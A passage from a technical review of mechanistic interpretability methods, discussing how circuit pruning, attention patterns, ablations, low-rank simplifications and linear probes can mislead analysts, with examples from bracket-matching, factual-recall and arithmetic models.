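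The same thing happened when the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing the second attention layer's outputs at the last position lowered the full model's probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. In the 158-piece circuit, removing those outputs left the probability near 1 under ordinary pruning but lowered it to 0.021 under worst-case removal, close to the full model's result. An analyst relying on ordinary pruning would have concluded that an essential step was unnecessary.

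Braun and colleagues think the problem probably affects most methods that find circuits by masking without an adversary. Their examples come from a dense model and use a different kind of component, so they don't directly measure the error in weight-sparse circuits.

Worst-case removal may make a correct circuit fail, because an adversary can combine small, meaningless effects from parts that the model isn't using. The commenter's group limits this by making the adversary choose one pattern of removal for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the noise in each one. The result also depends on how long the adversary searches. After 20 steps against the full set of pieces, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.83, where 0 means identical, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Braun and colleagues have no firm rule for how much resistance to demand,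 and suggest considering which removals researchers would realistically want to make.

Circuits that pass the stricter test are also harder to read. Braun and colleagues traced the main paths through the 150-piece circuit but did not try to understand all of it.

Some researchers build attribution graphs instead of using masks. These graphs estimate how strongly each part influenced a prediction. Drori expects them to be more faithful because they aren't built by directly searching for a low task loss, but wants this tested. Attribution graphs can fail in another way when their parts come from a separately trained replacement network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a popular kind of replacement network in a toy model whose true mechanism is known. The replacement could turn a multi-step chain into a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same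 answers.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on pruning, since they tested single weights in otherwise complete models. It is less clear that sparse models still have smaller circuits when the circuits must be faithful. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then repeating the comparison. Sparse models would keep their advantage if the stricter method enlarged all the circuits by a similar factor, but they could lose it if the original pruning had left out a larger share of their circuits than of the dense models' circuits.

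## Can each part be read correctly and the whole still be misunderstood?

Pruning can mislead because it changes what the remaining parts do. An analyst can also describe one part of an unpruned model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

### Attention that looks random in a model that works

Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, provide a simple example. With two types of bracket, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model needs the type of the last bracket still open. A head could get this information by attending to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported heads that did. It was natural to infer that transformers handle nesting this way.

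Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that the pattern isn't necessary. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under some technical conditions, such a model can be perfect on texts of every length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer's head. If $q$ is the position making the prediction, and $o$ and $c$ are an opening bracket and its partner, then

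$$e^{s_{qo}}\,v_o + e^{s_{qc}}\,v_c = 0$$

where $s$ is the attention score and $v$ is the value with its average subtracted. The proof imagines inserting the same matched pair again and again. If each copy left anything behind, the leftovers would eventually swamp the rest of the text, and the model could no longer tell which bracket was still open.

This condition leaves the head free to attend almost anywhere. Suppose it attends equally to all five tokens of "[()()", and each opening bracket writes 1 to a channel for its type while each closing bracket writes −1. The round brackets add up to 0 and the square one leaves 1/5, so the model can predict "]". If the head gave each opening round bracket three times as much attention as its partner, a value of −3 for the partner would restore the balance. (Deeper nests also need separate channels for each depth.)

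Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer models with one head per layer on two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. Every model got at least 97% of the tested closing brackets right, but most did not attend mainly to the last open bracket. The researchers compared attention patterns across 40 training runs by summing the squared differences between them. The sum averaged 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for those without, not far below the 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Models with fixed uniform attention were more than 99% accurate.

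Constraining the architecture narrowed the range of solutions but still allowed more than one. When Wen and colleagues used a first layer that supplied only type and depth, with the simplest encoding, the average difference between runs fell to 0.24. The patterns still changed with the learning rate and the encoding, and most still didn't point to the last open bracket. The abstract's phrase "vastly different solutions" fits the differences between these settings better than the differences between random seeds.

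How closely the pairs cancelled was a better guide to whether a model had learned the rule. Models whose pairs cancelled more closely did better on texts of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, and a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved their accuracy. An attention pattern can't show whether the pairs cancel, because cancellation also depends on the values. Inspecting one weight matrix wouldn't be enough either, since Wen and colleagues also prove that two transformers can share any one matrix and compute different things.

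Even a single network can support several explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logical functions. The search found several error-free circuits in each network and several valid interpretations of each circuit.

Hard attention, as in a Transformer Program, prevents this kind of cancellation inside a head, because the head copies a value from only one position. Most other constrained designs keep softmax attention, so their heads can still average values that cancel.

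### An important layer with a small ablation effect

Ablation, like an attention pattern, can mislead, because it can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied an ordinary 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect by passing its output directly through the unembedding, which shows how much it adds to the logit of the predicted token. They measured its total effect by replacing that output with the layer's output on other prompts and recomputing all the later layers.

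They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. These invented numbers show how that can happen:

| Contribution to the logit | Intact model | After ablating layer A |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Later attention layer | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Later feed-forward layer | −2.0 | −0.7 |
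| Total | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Layer A contributes 4, but ablating it lowers the total by only 1.2. The later layers make up the other 2.8, or 70% of layer A's contribution, which is about what McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers of the real model. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. An analyst who saw only the ablation result would wrongly infer that layer A hardly mattered. Comparing every layer's direct effect before and after the ablation shows that the later layers compensated for its loss.

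The rise in the later attention layer and the change in the feed-forward layer both have counterparts in the real model. Late feed-forward layers often lower the score of the most likely token, and they lower it less when an earlier layer no longer promotes it. At layer 23 of 32, these feed-forward layers accounted for almost all of the compensation. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches parts off during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was why GPT-2 learned backups.

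#### Backups and counterweights

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, also an ordinary model, has a clear example. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. The right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, fell by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

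Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when judged only by its activity, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. Their method therefore measures how much the effect of removing a head grows after the main heads are removed. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method using only the intact model. The figure dropped to about 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method depends on knowing which heads to remove first.

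In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that any part changes its behavior to compensate for an ablation. In the table above, the later feed-forward layer could follow the same rule in both cases, writing −0.7 minus 0.325 times layer A's contribution. That gives −2.0 in the intact model and −0.7 after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

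They tested this in four ordinary language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. They gradually changed those neurons' activations from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much later units contributed at each step. If the later units were emergency backups, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped. But in 68 of 81 units, the contribution changed linearly, and 52 of those units were counterweights. The contributions of seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit also changed linearly, and all seven heads were counterweights.

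The two accounts require different checks, because a counterweight already opposes the answer in the intact model and can be found by looking for negative contributions, while a dormant backup appears only after an ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also supports the counterweight account, since the neurons that compensated most in one small model usually had a negative effect before the ablation. But three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit the line, and the larger models have been tested only on the true-or-false task, so some real backups may remain.

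#### Redundancy that comes from the data

The structure of training text may lead models to develop redundant parts. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) traces the Hydra effect to hierarchical structure in that text. In a document, for example, the overall topic shapes each passage, and each passage shapes its words. Separate passages give separate evidence about the topic, so different parts of a model can each learn to infer it. Once one part has inferred the topic, another adds little, and removing either has little effect.

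Their theorem goes further and states that, under several assumptions, removing one of these parts leaves the right token's score at least as high as before, on average. But McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored only about 70% of the loss. Diminishing returns, one of the theorem's assumptions, isn't enough on its own for full compensation. If one estimate raises the score to 3 and two raise it to 4, removing either one still lowers it by 1.

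The experiments better support the general idea. Rohweder and colleagues trained identical small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequence with similar surface statistics, one with a hidden topic shared by all its segments and one without. Ablating single heads produced clear compensation only in the models trained with the shared topic. For whole layers, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

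In larger models, the researchers measured only whole layers. A model trained on text from an artificial grammar showed more compensation than OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language. There was no compensation in a model trained on text where each token depended only on the few before it. All of these were ordinary transformers. If the explanation is right, training on natural language would favor redundancy in a constrained transformer too.

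### Which separations could prevent compensation?

Ablating a component can change a later component's output only if a path connects them. A design that removes all such paths therefore prevents the later component from responding, regardless of the training data. An analyst can read the paths from the gates in a Transformer Program and check which heads could respond. Weight-sparse models have far fewer direct connections than ordinary models, but signals can still spread through several layers.

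The two-stream designs leave most of the paths for compensation open. In the Dual-Stream Transformer, feed-forward layers read everything that attention writes, so they can offset it, and a later head can respond by attending somewhere else. A backup head can still copy the same word from the original embeddings when the token stream is frozen, and it can still respond through its queries and keys when mixing is independent. Normalising each slice separately probably helps little, because Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

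Removing paths doesn't prevent duplication. If two heads each contribute 5 and a total of 4 is enough for the right answer, removing either head leaves the answer unchanged, even though the other head's output stays the same. The Discrete Transformer learned such duplicates when it had more parts than a task required.

Kerce tested separation directly with two models that both had separate streams, a frozen token stream and a learned gate on each head. One had the usual training objective. The other also had to predict the next token from the stream at every layer, which was meant to discourage layers from leaving the work to later ones. The table shows how the probability of the right answer changed, in percentage points, when Kerce removed two heads chosen for each task:

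| Task | Test cases | Usual objective | Prediction at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 16 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Pronouns that require world knowledge | 50 | +0.05 | +1.15 |

Kerce concludes that separating the streams isn't enough to stop compensation and that the extra objective exposes what each head does. The first conclusion is likely, especially since the paper's equations let every component read both streams. But the small effects in the first column may not be due to compensation. The heads are in layer 5, and if layers are numbered from zero, as in the equations, that is the last of six, so only one feed-forward layer could respond to their removal. Kerce also reports the same head numbers for both models, but separately trained models may use different heads for the same task. In the last row, removing the heads slightly improved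 the answers, and the claimed 23-fold larger effect comes from dividing by 0.05. Measuring the direct effects before and after each ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did, would show whether anything had compensated.

### Simplifications that fail on new text

Even when a head does attend to the last open bracket, an analyst can be wrong about how the head finds it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary two-layer transformers on 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Unlike most of Wen and colleagues' models, these learned something close to the expected pattern. The first layer computed the depth of each bracket, and the second used the depth to find the last open one.

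To understand such a head, researchers often keep only the few directions along which its keys and queries vary most. Friedman and colleagues put these simplified keys and queries back into the model and compared its predictions with the original's. With four directions, the two models agreed on nearly 100% of predictions for inputs whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. That would normally count as good evidence that the four directions explain the head's behavior.

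On unfamiliar arrangements, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. On a test of deeper nesting, the original got about 75% right. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original could still succeed.

The discarded directions seem to have mattered even though they varied little. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified vectors captured coarse facts, such as whether a depth was odd or even. Suppose one number in a key is 5 or −5 depending on whether the depth is odd or even, and another is 0.3 or −0.3 depending on a finer distinction. The larger number accounts for 99.6% of the variance, so the simplification would drop the smaller one, which might determine the answer in an unfamiliar text.

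A different simplification made the model look more accurate than it was. When the researchers made the second-layer head attend only to its highest-scoring token, the model's predictions matched the original's except on deeper nests, where the simplified version did slightly better. The original had sometimes given the right bracket the most attention but still answered wrongly because the rest of its attention was spread over other tokens. An analyst who described the head as looking up the last open bracket would have missed those mistakes. This error can't arise in a Transformer Program, where each head already attends to only one token.

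Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in ordinary four-layer models trained on Java code to predict the next character. They simplified one head at a time, reducing its 64-number keys and queries to 16 directions. Simplifying one head that resembled an induction head had an especially large effect. When the original model correctly predicted a character in a name that had already appeared, the simplified model made the same prediction 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on other programming languages. Agreement was no worse on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

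### Information that is present but not used

In the bracket models, the simplification left out something the head needed. An analyst can also find information that is really there and wrongly assume that the model uses it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this with an arithmetic task. A model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and has to give that digit of $N$ written in base $B$. The answer is

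$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

which means dividing $N$ by $B^D$, rounding down, and taking the remainder after dividing by $B$. For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 0$, the answer is 15.

Darade and Thorat trained three ordinary ten-layer transformers, which averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they had not seen. They then looked for the steps of the formula with linear probes. A probe tries to predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. The table shows how well the best probes did, where 1 is perfect, and how well the same method did from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone:

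| Quantity | From the three inputs | From the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| $N/B^D$ | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Answer | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The probes decoded the first three quantities most clearly at the token for $D$, and the answer later, where the model writes its output. This suggests that the model computes the quotient at $D$ and sends it to the output. But some of the intermediate quantities were almost as easy to decode before training, when the model couldn't yet do the task.

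To find out what the output positions take from $D$, the researchers replaced the keys and values read there with those from another prompt. For example, the original prompt might be for the last digit of 255 in base 16, which is 15, and the other for the last digit of 100, which is 4. If the output positions read a quotient from $D$, the replacement should have moved the answer away from 15. But the model kept its original answer every time when the prompts differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. When they differed only in $D$, it switched to the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore used $D$ only to determine which digit to report.

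The output positions read most of this information in the early layers. Stopping them from reading $D$ in the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75%, while stopping them in the first three reduced it to 55.85%. A separate search for the necessary attention routes found that the model kept $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly separate and brought them together only at the output. Keeping about 28% of the possible connections between positions preserved 93.4% accuracy. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still compute a quotient there.

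Readable value channels like Oskin's would not prevent this mistake, because they show only that a feature is present. In a Transformer Program, an analyst can at least rule out any variable that nothing reads, but still has to check how the model uses the others.
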